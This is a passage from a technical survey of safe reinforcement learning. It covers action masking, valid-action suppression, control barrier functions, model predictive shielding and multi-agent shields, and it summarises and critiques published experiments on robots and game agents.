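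Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs for each. The safeguarded learners never violated the safety rule, while the ordinary learners still did after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. The masking average combines masks over separate actions, which worked well, with the mask that shrinks the range, which had mixed results on the quadrotor. That mask requires the safe range to be a box centered on the middle of the full range, a shape real safe sets seldom have. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masks to more general shapes.

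Results also depended on how the learners recorded corrections. For both replacement and projection, the best results came from storing the original choice and adding a penalty, even a constant one, whenever the safeguard intervened. These learners also needed the fewest corrections and earned more reward than the ordinary learners. Storing the substitute helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially under proximal policy optimization. This is probably because a random substitute tends to be further from anything the policy would have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments. Penalties also seem to serve a different purpose here than in µRTS. The safeguard has already made the step safe, so the penalty is only needed to train the learner to rely less on the safeguard.

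Projection needs this extra signal because it can turn different choices into the same action. In the example, every choice above 4 leads to the same action, next state and reward. A learner that currently chooses 7 gets the same result from 6 and 8, so nothing moves it back toward the safe range, even if the best action is 1. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of building a projection into a learner. The safeguard can be part of the environment, so that the learner only observes its effects, or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that the learner computes gradients through it. Both versions have the same optimal value, but aliasing affects them differently.

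When the safeguard is part of the environment, a learner with perfect estimates would have a completely flat reward beyond the boundary, but imperfect estimates can leave some slope to follow. When the safeguard is part of the policy, the gradient toward the safe range is zero however good the estimates are. In experiments on four control tasks, with seven training runs per setting, deterministic policies with the safeguard in the policy failed to converge in several runs. Adding a penalty that grew with the distance between the chosen and the corrected action solved the problem. With the penalty, this version matched or exceeded the one with the safeguard in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For the one tested algorithm with random policies, the two versions were mathematically identical. But in a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles, penalties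 slightly lowered that algorithm's reward.

Building a mask over discrete actions takes computation because the program has to check every action in the current state, whereas replacing an action with a fallback requires only one action known to be safe.

### Valid actions that unmasked training suppresses

The proof that masked gradients are valid does not explain why agents learn so badly without a mask. One reason may be that agents in µRTS wasted most of their steps on invalid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause, which affects states the agent has not reached yet.

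Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" works only on the staircase. Everywhere else it does nothing and wastes a step, so each update in the corridor lowers its probability. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, these updates also lower the probability of descending on the staircase. By the time the agent gets there, it almost never tries the action it needs.

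Their theorem describes this for a policy whose logit for action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is the list of features that the network computes for the state, and w_a is a list of weights for the action. Let c(s) be the probability of the invalid action in s multiplied by how much worse it is than the policy's average action there. One update with learning rate η then lowers the logit at the unvisited state s* by

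κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)],

where the average E runs over the states that the agent visits. This is positive whenever the features of the staircase overlap with those of the corridor. If K is the total of these reductions so far and there are n actions, the probability of the action at s* is at most e^(−K)/n. The reason is that an update raises some logits by exactly as much as it lowers others. The average logit therefore stays the same, and the sum in the softmax denominator cannot fall below its starting value. With 43 actions, each begins with a probability of 0.023. When K reaches 5, the probability of descending is at most 0.00016.

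The theorem assumes that the action is invalid, and worse than the best valid action, in every state visited so far. It also assumes that all actions start out equally likely and that the features stay fixed during training, whereas a neural network's features change. The suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe as exponential is exponential in K, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes less likely.

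Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping choices random, which limits the suppression. The theorem guarantees that the probability stays above exp(−r/(β(1−γ))), where r is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. With a largest reward of 1 and the experiments' settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this floor is e^(−10,000). The bonus may work better in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

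The experiments used Craftax (a survival game with 43 actions), a simpler version of Craftax, and a corridor of rooms in the game environment MiniHack. In Craftax, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps of unmasked training, and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million steps. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, the probability of opening an adjacent closed door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

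The effect on the final score was smaller than these figures suggest. Craftax training ran for a billion steps, so the agents had time to recover. The table gives their average returns over four runs for each of three types of network.

| Network | Craftax, no mask | Craftax, mask | Simpler version, no mask | Simpler version, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
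| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

In these experiments, suppression mostly delayed learning. In MiniHack, the hybrid network needed 84% of its training steps to reach the full return without a mask and 63% with one. A learner with far fewer training steps might never recover.

The same mechanism should affect learners that are penalized for unsafe actions, although Zabounidis and colleagues did not test this. Suppose two robots share a doorway and each is penalized for entering when the other is in the way. If a robot's network represents occupied and free doorways in similar ways, penalties for entering an occupied doorway also make the robot less likely to enter a free one, and it may end up waiting at an empty doorway. A mask that forbids entering only when the doorway is occupied avoids this, because the forbidden action produces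 no gradient.

### What happens without the mask

For the same reason, masking does not teach the learner that a forbidden action is bad. In the example with logits of 1, 2 and 0, suppose training raises the first logit to 3 and lowers the third to −2. With the mask, the learner takes the first action 99% of the time. If the mask is then removed, it takes the forbidden second action 27% of the time, because training never changed that logit.

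Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the masks from their trained µRTS agents. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest, where the agents tried to select an invalid unit at least 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, except on the smallest map, where a penalty of 0.01 had been enough.

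Zabounidis and colleagues found that the performance of masked agents collapsed once they no longer had the true masks. In Craftax, masked agents of all three types scored −0.9, meaning they lost health and achieved almost nothing. In MiniHack, their returns fell from between 0.9 and 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. It is unclear from the paper whether these agents ran with no mask or with masks from an untrained predictor, which would also block valid actions and so exaggerate the collapse. Measurements of the networks do support the explanation, however. In masked agents, the features for states where an action was valid and states where it was not had a correlation of about 0.8 or more, so the network had hardly learned to tell them apart.

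Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns with the true masks, then use the predictions when the true masks are no longer available. Training gives more weight to mistakes about actions the policy would otherwise choose often, because these do the most damage. The hybrid network scored 48.8 in Craftax with the true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, a loss of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2% because they compare the 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without masks. With predicted masks, the network therefore did about as well as that agent, but no better.

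The predictions were 99% accurate. If that rate applies to each entry of the mask, a mask over 43 actions contains a mistake about once every two or three steps. In Craftax, an invalid action only wastes a step, but if the mask encodes safety, a single wrong entry could allow a crash. A learned mask therefore cannot replace a computed one where a guarantee is needed.

### Masks that encode the rules of a game

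Most masks in published systems encode which actions are possible. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), a study of learning agents that defend industrial control systems, notes that research on StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masks mainly to handle the huge number of actions. Its own masks make learning more efficient and the simulation more realistic, and it leaves safety-based masks to future work. In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, several agents divide the work on an assembly line, and the masks remove infeasible assignments.

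Masks that encode only what is possible suit a group of agents well. Whether a unit can move north or a player can afford an item usually depends on the current state and not on what the others choose at the same moment, so each agent can have its own list of allowed actions, and the lists together allow every possible joint action. Safety can depend on the others' simultaneous choices, as in the doorway case, where these masks would let both agents enter.

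A similar problem appears within a single agent's action. An order in µRTS has eight components, including the unit, the type of action, a direction and a target. On the largest map, one list of all the combinations would have about three billion entries, so the network scores the components separately and needs only 1,188 scores. Separate lists of allowed values for the components permit every combination of those values, as separate lists for agents do. Huang and Ontañón masked only the unit and the target, so their agents could still combine a valid unit with a direction that made no sense for it. In a game, such a mistake wastes one order.

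Masks that do encode safety are common in one field, autonomous driving. Krasowski and colleagues list six studies that use them there, for example to rule out speeds at which a car could no longer avoid the one ahead. They also note that the theory of masked gradients assumes the allowed actions are already known. This is usually true only in games and grid worlds. Elsewhere, a designer has to compute the allowed actions, either by solving a safety game for a single learner, as in the previous section, or by dividing a shield for the whole group into one list per agent.

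## Safety filters for moving robots (2016 onward)

An action mask removes actions from a list, but a robot that sets its own speed or steering angle can choose any value in a range. Engineers who work on cars, drones and mobile robots therefore use filters, which check each proposed movement against a formula or a simulation and correct it if necessary.

### Hard limits outside the learned policy

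Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why a penalty for accidents is not enough to make a learned driving policy safe. Suppose every accident-free drive earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a drive with an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected reward by about pr. With a penalty of 1,000 and one accident in 100,000 attempts to overtake, the loss is only 0.01 per attempt. A reckless policy that earns 0.02 more by overtaking more often would still have the higher expected reward.

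The penalty for an accident has to be much larger than a billion to make accidents rarer than one in a billion drives. With an accident probability p of 10⁻⁹ and a penalty r of 10¹⁰, the variance of the reward is about pr² = 10¹¹, and a policy gradient estimated from such noisy rewards is almost useless. The learner would also experience only one accident per billion drives on average.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the policy into two parts. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then looks for the one-second path that best fits these desires and meets hard constraints. For example, a path must not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. Poor learning can make the car slow or indecisive,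 but the planner still discards every path that breaks a constraint.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and some on each side have to cross to the other. The policy first imitated human drivers and then trained in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning against each other for ten rounds. The researchers call this a demonstration and not a reproducible experiment because the software and data are proprietary. They provide videos but no accident counts.

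The constraints they list depend on correct predictions of what other drivers will do and cover only the next second. At 16 meters per second, the speed in one of their calculations, a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs two seconds to stop. A path can therefore be clear for the full second and still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. The cart near the end of its track had the same problem at position 4 and speed 2.

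### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Control barrier functions address this problem for continuous motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The value of h is then a safety margin, and the controller must choose actions for which

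dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, the margin may shrink quickly. At the boundary it may not shrink at all. The function h is a control barrier function if some available action meets this condition in every state.

A common choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant rate γ, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses. A margin that starts at h₀ is then at least h₀e^(−γt) after time t, so it never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues report a theorem that if the slope of h is not zero on the boundary, any controller that meets the condition and changes smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modeling error pushes the system out, the same condition drives it back.

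Some earlier versions did not let the margin shrink, so a robot could never move closer to an obstacle. The newer condition is much less strict. If the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, h meets the definition for a suitable α.

The condition also gives a filter, which replaces a proposed action u₀ with the action u that meets the condition and minimizes ‖u − u₀‖². For many robots the condition is a linear inequality in u, so this optimization problem is small enough to solve at every control step. If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it projects u₀ onto the permitted set, so a learner behind the filter has to deal with the action aliasing described in the previous section.

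The rate determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a version for discrete time steps, in which each step may use up at most a fraction s of the margin. With s = 1, the filter allows any move that ends inside the safe set, as the cart's shield does. With s near 0, the filter slows the system long before it reaches the boundary. The method has also been used on machines larger than small robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on the VISTA F-16 jet.

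### Two robots with one limit

Two robots drive toward each other along a line, and each sets its own speed. They must stay at least 1 meter apart, so h = distance − 1. At a distance of 3 meters, h is 2. With a rate of 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 meter per second. Since h shrinks as fast as the gap closes, the robots' speeds may add up to at most 1 meter per second. This is a shared constraint, one that depends on the choices of several agents together.

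A central filter can enforce the limit directly. If the robots propose speeds of 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 0.4 too high, and the smallest correction takes 0.2 off each, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. Without a central filter, the designer can split the limit equally, capping each robot's closing speed at 0.5. The total then never exceeds 1, and neither robot needs the other's chosen speed.

The equal split rules out some safe pairs of speeds. If one robot proposes a speed of 1 and the other proposes 0, the central filter changes nothing, but the split cuts the first robot to 0.5. If each robot can choose any speed from 0 to 1, the safe pairs form a triangle, and the split permits only a square with half its area. No other pair of separate limits covers more of the triangle. The doorway example had the same problem, because separate lists could permit only a rectangle of joint actions.

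The split also works only if both robots obey it. If the second robot closes at 1 m/s whatever happens, it leaves the first robot no allowance. The table shows the limits at several distances, in meters and meters per second.

| Distance | Margin h | Combined limit | Equal share | Left for one robot if the other closes at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | must back away at 0.5 |
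| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | must back away at 1 |

If the first robot keeps using its equal share, the gap initially closes at 1.5 instead of 1, and the robots break the 1-meter rule after about 1.6 seconds. To prevent this, the first robot would have to measure the other's speed and follow the last column, which requires room to back away. If it could not measure the speed, it would have to assume the worst. Two robots that both assumed the worst would never come closer than 3 meters to each other, even if both meant to drive carefully. The equal split avoids this caution as a social law does, by having each robot rely on the other's obedience.

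### Robots that need room to brake

Real robots cannot change speed instantly, so distance alone is a poor margin. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, treat each robot's acceleration as its action and build braking into the margin:

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v.

Here d is the distance between two robots, D the smallest distance allowed, v the speed at which the gap closes, and a₁ and a₂ the robots' maximum accelerations. The square root is the highest closing speed from which both robots, braking as hard as they can, still stop at distance D. If an agile robot can accelerate at up to 1.2 meters per second squared, a heavy one at up to 0.6, and d is 0.4 meters more than D, this speed is √(2 × 1.8 × 0.4) = 1.2 meters per second.

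Wang and colleagues start from a central filter with one constraint for every pair of robots, then divide each constraint between the two robots in proportion to their acceleration limits. In the example, the agile robot takes two thirds of the allowance and the heavy one a third, and two equal robots take half each. Adding the two robots' inequalities gives back the original constraint, which proves that the pair stays safe if both robots keep to their shares.

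Two neighboring robots stay safe even if they use different rates γ, because the sum of their inequalities is a constraint with a weighted average of the two rates. A robot with a higher rate drives straight on while the other moves around it, so a designer can use the rates to give some robots priority, as with an ambulance in traffic. A robot also does not need to know its neighbor's acceleration limit. It can start with a low guess and raise it as it watches the neighbor move, and the proof still holds as long as the guess never exceeds the true limit.

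They tested the method with six simulated robots and four real ones that had to swap places. The nimble robots turned aside while the heavy one kept going, and all of them arrived. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers run experiments on real robots remotely. Similar filters there change users' commands only when a collision is imminent, and ten robots swapped positions with the filters on. The setting resembles the building full of robots that Shoham and Tennenholtz started with.

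Wang and colleagues also report two weaknesses. Robots with conflicting goals sometimes reach a deadlock in which all are safe but none makes progress. In crowds, constraints from different neighbors can contradict each other. For example, a robot with reckless neighbors closing in from both sides may have to back away from both at once. Filters can also cause problems for a single system. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would always reach their goal without a filter. Adding a filter may cause the system to come to rest somewhere else, circle forever or drift away without limit.

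### Switching to a backup controller

A barrier function requires a formula for the safe set, which is hard to find for robots with realistic steering among many obstacles. Model predictive shielding replaces the formula with a simulation before every step. It simulates the proposed action followed by a backup controller, typically one that brakes as hard as possible and then stands still. If the simulated robot comes to rest without a collision, the real robot may take the action. Otherwise it brakes at once, which is safe because the previous step's check already simulated braking from this state.

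With several robots, a simple version of this check makes all of them brake as soon as one is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) lets the others continue where possible. It simulates one step in which every robot follows its learned policy, then simulates all of them braking. Any robot that would collide switches to its backup policy for the current step, and MAMPS repeats the check with the new combination of policies.

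The check must be repeated because one robot's braking can endanger another. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots must brake to avoid an obstacle. The robot on the right would then run into it, so it must brake too, while the robot on the left carries on. If a check fails but finds no further robot to switch to braking, all robots brake. The number of checks is at most one more than the number of robots, so 20 robots need at most 21, whereas trying every combination would take over a million. This shortcut may make more robots brake than necessary.

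The safety proof assumes that the simulation predicts the motion exactly. If a wheel slips and the robot takes longer to stop than simulated, the guarantee no longer applies. The check also assumes that every robot will brake when told to, which is reasonable for a team under one controller but not for a human driver in the way. Brorholt and colleagues add that the central check does not scale to large groups.

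Zhang, Bastani and Kumar tested the method on trained policies, with three or four robots and as many obstacles, over 500 runs per setting. Without a shield, four robots among four obstacles stayed safe less than half the time, even though training had penalized collisions. With either shield, no robot collided in any run. Their selective method often reached goals about ten times as frequently as the version that makes every robot brake. With three robots, it reached nearly as many goals as the unshielded policy, but with four it reached far fewer, probably because the robots got in each other's way more often and spent more time braking.

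### Learned barrier functions

Barrier functions are hard to write by hand, so several groups have trained neural networks to find them. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two networks together, a policy and a function h that each agent computes from its own state and the neighbors it can observe. The training penalizes h for being negative at starting states, for being positive in dangerous states, and for shrinking faster than the barrier condition allows.

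Qin and colleagues describe the result as a contract among agents. If every agent meets the condition for its own h, the whole group is safe without a central controller. The networks accept any number of neighbors, so they could train with 8 agents and run the policy with up to 1,024. They report that collision rates stayed low.

Later work represents the agents as a graph that links nearby agents. The two-robot problem remains, because the constraint on one agent's action includes its neighbor's action. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) therefore trains a separate policy that each agent can run on local information. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, improved on an earlier graph method that ignored motor limits and could leave agents in deadlock. They again trained with 8 agents and tested with more than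 1,000.

In crowded two-dimensional settings with obstacles, the success rate rose from about 20% with the earlier method to over 95%. In complex settings with more realistic motion, it rose from under 10% to over 55%. In tests without obstacles, the share of agents that stayed safe was about 5% higher than with other methods for simple linear motion and more than 30% higher for nonlinear motion. The group also used the method to fly small drones, including eight that swapped places.

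A learned certificate is weaker than a proved one because the barrier condition has to hold in every state, and training checks it only in the states it samples. A network can satisfy the condition at a million sampled states and violate it at one between them. For the two robots on a line, a short calculation covers every distance, because if each closes at no more than 0.25h, together they close at no more than 0.5h. *GCBF+* proves that a single function can protect a group of any size, but the proof assumes the function already meets the condition. Brorholt and colleagues likewise object that building the certificate into the training loss encourages safety without guaranteeing it.

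Qin and colleagues prove a bound on how well their trained function does on new data, but only on data from the same source as the training data. Once the policy is running, its own choices determine which states the agents reach, and these may differ from the training states. To reduce this difference, they alternate between running the current policy and training on the states it reaches. They argue that the difference becomes negligible once this process settles down, but they leave a full proof to later work. Learned models weaken the guarantee of discrete shields in a similar way. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, claim only that their shields ensure safety with high probability.

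A learned contract also depends on which neighbors follow it. Zhang, So and colleagues criticize an earlier learned method because it could not tell other controlled agents from obstacles. The agents became overcautious if the method treated every neighbor as an obstacle, and could collide with obstacles if it expected them to help avoid collisions.

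## Shields over joint actions (2019 to 2021)

A central shield checks every agent's choice before any takes effect, so it avoids the losses that come with separate limits for each agent. When two choices conflict, however, the designer must decide which agent the shield should correct.

### Choosing which agent to correct

In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) let the designer assign a cost to each correction a shield makes to the actions of agents that do not learn. Their main example is a warehouse where three drones carry packages from two rows of shelves to a loading area and have to visit a charging station. Different teams, each with its own goals, often write the programs for such agents, and the combined programs can break rules that no single team considered. Generating correct programs for all the agents together is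 rarely an option, because for most patterns of communication between agents no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore attach one shield to the outputs of the whole group, as earlier work did for a single circuit.

The designer supplies a cost function, which assigns zero if the shield leaves the outputs alone and a positive number to each possible change. One simple version assigns 1 to any correction, and another assigns 1 for each corrected agent. At the doorway, where two agents must not enter together, both versions assign 1 whichever agent the shield holds back. If the designer instead assigns 5 to correcting agent 1 and 1 to correcting agent 2, the shield holds back agent 2 whenever both try to enter. This resembles the social law that restricts agent 2, except that agent 2 can still go through whenever agent 1 waits.

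The shield minimizes the total cost of a deviation period, which runs from its first correction until its output next agrees with the agents' own choices. Suppose that holding back one agent costs 1 per step and may take five steps, while moving the other out of the way costs 3 and ends the conflict at once. The shield then moves the second agent, although correcting it costs more per step. To limit how long a conflict can last, the designer assumes that the agents never make more than b wrong choices in a row. If they do, the shield still enforces the safety rule, but the bound on the cost no longer holds. The calculation also ignores errors after the deviation period ends, so Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend the method for systems where errors are rare, which excludes most learners that are still exploring.

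Fixed correction costs can lead the shield to correct the same agent every time, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also define a fair shield. If there are infinitely many conflicts that the shield could resolve either with or without correcting a certain agent, it must leave that agent uncorrected in infinitely many of them. This requirement is weak, since a shield can correct agent 1 at the doorway in 999 of every 1,000 conflicts and still meet it. The paper gives an algorithm for fair shields but tests only the cost-minimizing kind.

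In tests with two agents on a grid with one charging cell, the program took about 5 minutes with b = 2 and 18 minutes with b = 5. For the three drones in the warehouse, it took 1.8 hours and 3.7 hours, and the game had about 750,000 states in the larger case. The extra agent explains only part of the difference, because the warehouse also has more complicated rules than the grid, such as one that no drone may run out of power away from the charging station.

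### One shield for all the learners

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues applied shields to groups of learning agents in 2021. Their shields work with any learning algorithm, as a corrective shield for a single learner does. Adalat and colleagues date multi-agent shielding from the 2021 paper, although the warehouse shield appeared in 2019.

The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' choices as possible. Every agent then receives the environment's reward for the joint action carried out. Each agent whose choice the shield changed also receives a fixed penalty, meant to teach it to stop proposing such actions.

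The running example is a row of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. The coarse model records only the distance between the agents, not the rewards or goals. The safety rule is that the agents must never share a cell, and that neighbors must not move into or through each other. The rule forbids three of the nine joint actions: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, and the two swap places.

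The program combines the model and the rule into a safety game, as for a single learner. One player, the environment, picks what the shield observes, and the other picks the joint action for all the agents. The agents are therefore on the same side, and the shield does not have to be safe against each agent's worst choice, because it can overrule any of them. In the six-cell example, the shield permits all six safe joint actions, whereas a separate list of allowed actions for each agent could permit at most four, for example by letting blue move left or stay and orange move right or stay.

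Solving the game also rules out dangerous joint actions that are missing from the list of forbidden moves. If orange were in cell 5 and both agents moved toward each other, they would meet in cell 4. The rule forbids sharing a cell, so the shield blocks this joint action too, even though the rule forbids no particular moves at that distance.

Let W be the winning region, l the current observation, g the current state of the game and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows joint action a. The shield's output is

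λ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) is in W, and otherwise ā,

where ā is a joint action that leads to W and differs from a in the fewest agents' choices. This is the cost function that charges 1 per corrected agent, applied to a single step.

The rule of fewest changes often leaves several options open. Suppose blue stays and orange tries to move left into its cell. Changing any one of three choices would prevent the collision, since orange could stay, orange could move right, or blue could move left and make room. In the example, the shield makes orange stay and gives it a penalty of 1. If the shield had moved blue instead, blue would have received the penalty even though it was standing still. When the agents try to swap places, making both stand still would change two choices, so the rule requires one agent to turn around and move ahead of the other. The rule does not determine which agent turns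 around, but a designer could do so by assigning a weight to each change.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that the shield is correct by applying the single-learner argument to joint actions. The game starts in W, the shield blocks every joint action that could leave W, and it can always find a replacement that stays in W. This argument does not depend on how the agents choose their actions, so it covers random exploration and agents with conflicting goals.

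Besides a sound model and full information about the agents' states and choices, the proof requires every agent to carry out the corrected action. In a simulator they always do, because every action reaches the environment through the shield. But a fleet of robots from different manufacturers would have to accept the shield's commands.

The convergence result for a single learner does not carry over to several learners, because each one learns while the others' policies keep changing. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore use experiments, not a general analysis, to test how shielding affects learning.

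### Why the computation grows exponentially

The program that solves the game has to consider every joint action in every combination of the agents' states. If each of n agents can be in any of 50 cells and has five actions, there are 50ⁿ combinations of positions and 5ⁿ joint actions. Two agents give 62,500 cases and four give about 3.9 billion, because each added agent multiplies the number by 250.

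A coarser model starts with fewer states, but the number of joint states still multiplies with each added agent, and a rule that needs memory, such as one about who used the charger last, multiplies it again. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. The limit may differ with other maps and tools, since Bharadwaj and colleagues managed three drones by reducing the warehouse to a small set of locations and 17 precomputed flight paths.

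Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same objection to any method that computes the whole solution at design time, since it must cover all possible behaviors of every agent. They add that these methods require each agent to know the state of every other. Later researchers look for decentralized shields.

### Dividing the map

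Agents that are far apart cannot collide on the next step, so the shield does not need to consider them together. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use this fact in their second design, factored shielding. The designer divides the map into blocks and computes one shield for each. Each shield covers the agents in its block, and an agent changes shields when it moves to another block.

In the row of six cells, shield S₁ covers cells 1 to 3 and shield S₂ covers cells 4 to 6. When orange, in cell 4, chooses to move left, the program turns the move into two requests, one to leave S₂ and one to join S₁. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its own block and replaces the unsafe ones with a default action, which here is to stay. A final step lets an agent cross only if both shields approve. If blue remains in cell 3, S₁ rejects orange's request to join, so orange stays in cell 4 even though S₂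 approved its departure.

A third agent makes this harder. Suppose a green agent in cell 5 wants to move into cell 4 as orange leaves. S₂ has no information about whether S₁ will admit orange. If S₂ let green move and S₁ refused orange, the two would collide in cell 4. The designer therefore builds each shield to be safe even if the neighboring shield refuses every request to cross, so green has to wait until orange has left.

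The argument for correctness is by cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own block safe, and together the blocks cover the map. If an agent crosses with the approval of both shields, its move is safe in both blocks. If the new shield refuses, the agent stays, which its old shield has already allowed for. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not say what happens if the old shield refuses and the new one agrees, but an agent that fails to arrive cannot collide with anyone in the new block.

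The argument works for collisions because any collision happens inside one block or at a border that two shields check. It would not work for the ten machines on one circuit, where the danger depends on how many machines are running anywhere in the building. The argument also requires a default action that is always available and safe. Staying put is such an action on a grid, where agents can stop instantly, but a car at speed has none, so its designer would have to include braking in each shield's model.

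Each shield monitors a limited number of agents at once, and the designer fixes that limit in advance. With two agents and a 3-by-3 block, each agent is in one of nine cells or outside the block, which gives 100 combinations of positions however large the map is. A larger map needs more shields, so the work grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The size of each shield still grows exponentially with the number of agents it can monitor at once. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose the blocks by hand and left automatic division to future work.

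Waiting at borders slows the agents. With a central shield, orange and green could move left together, one behind the other, but with factored shields, green waits a step at the border. Two agents that approach the same border from opposite sides can also hold each other up, since each shield has to allow for the other blocking its agent. Xiao and colleagues call this coordination overhead and attribute it to the lack of shared information between the shields. Their design merges the shields of agents that come close to each other.

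### Results on the two-agent maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two agents each had to reach their own target. An agent lost 1 point for a valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for colliding with the other agent, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran 10 test episodes in which they still chose 5% of their actions at random. The results were averaged over ten repetitions. The factored shields covered blocks of 3 by 3 cells. Computing a shield took under two minutes in every experiment.

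The agents learned by CQ-learning, in which each agent considers the other's position only where conflicts have occurred. The table gives the average reward, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Collisions without a shield | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 0.4 | 89.53 (8.7) | 93.85 (7.0) | 93.74 (7.3) |
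| Pentagon | 10 | 0.2 | 88.96 (11.0) | 88.44 (12.1) | 84.88 (13.2) |
| MIT | 18 | 0.9 | 30.38 (42.9) | 73.94 (28.4) | 37.96 (30.0) |
| SUNY | 10 | 0.3 | 84.78 (14.0) | 88.44 (12.0) | 83.77 (14.0) |

Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions on any map, and by this stage the unshielded agents rarely collided. The collision figures appear to be totals for the ten test episodes. A simpler learner on the SUNY map had 72.6 collisions and a reward of about −160, but that many collisions in each episode would have lowered its reward by over 2,000 points. If the figures are totals, the unshielded agents collided about once in 11 test episodes on the MIT map and once in 50 on the Pentagon map. Some of these collisions may come from the 5% of actions that were random rather than from what the agents had learned.

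The central shield raised the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on the fourth. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. Apart from the MIT map, the differences are at most about five points, and the paper reports only averages, without the spread between runs, so small differences may not mean much.

On the MIT map, the central shield more than doubled CQ-learning's reward, from 30.38 to 73.94. But independent Q-learning, a simpler method in which each agent ignores the other, scored 77.33 there without a shield and without a collision. CQ-learning did unusually badly on this map, and the shield made up for most of that.

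The factored shields did much worse than the central one on this map, although their agents needed only about 1.6 more steps. An agent that reaches its target in 30 moves without hitting anything earns about 70 points. The agents with factored shields must therefore have lost about 30 points for reasons other than the extra steps, perhaps by hitting walls or failing to reach their targets in some episodes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention that delays at borders can make policies worse under factored shields, but delays alone cannot explain a gap of this size.

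### Raising the penalty instead

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty for collisions could replace the shield. On the same maps, they raised the penalty step by step and repeated the training each time. They again ran 10 test episodes after 1,000 episodes of training, with ten runs per setting.

With independent Q-learning, no penalty reliably prevented collisions in the test episodes. Higher penalties also made the agents take more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid risking a collision.

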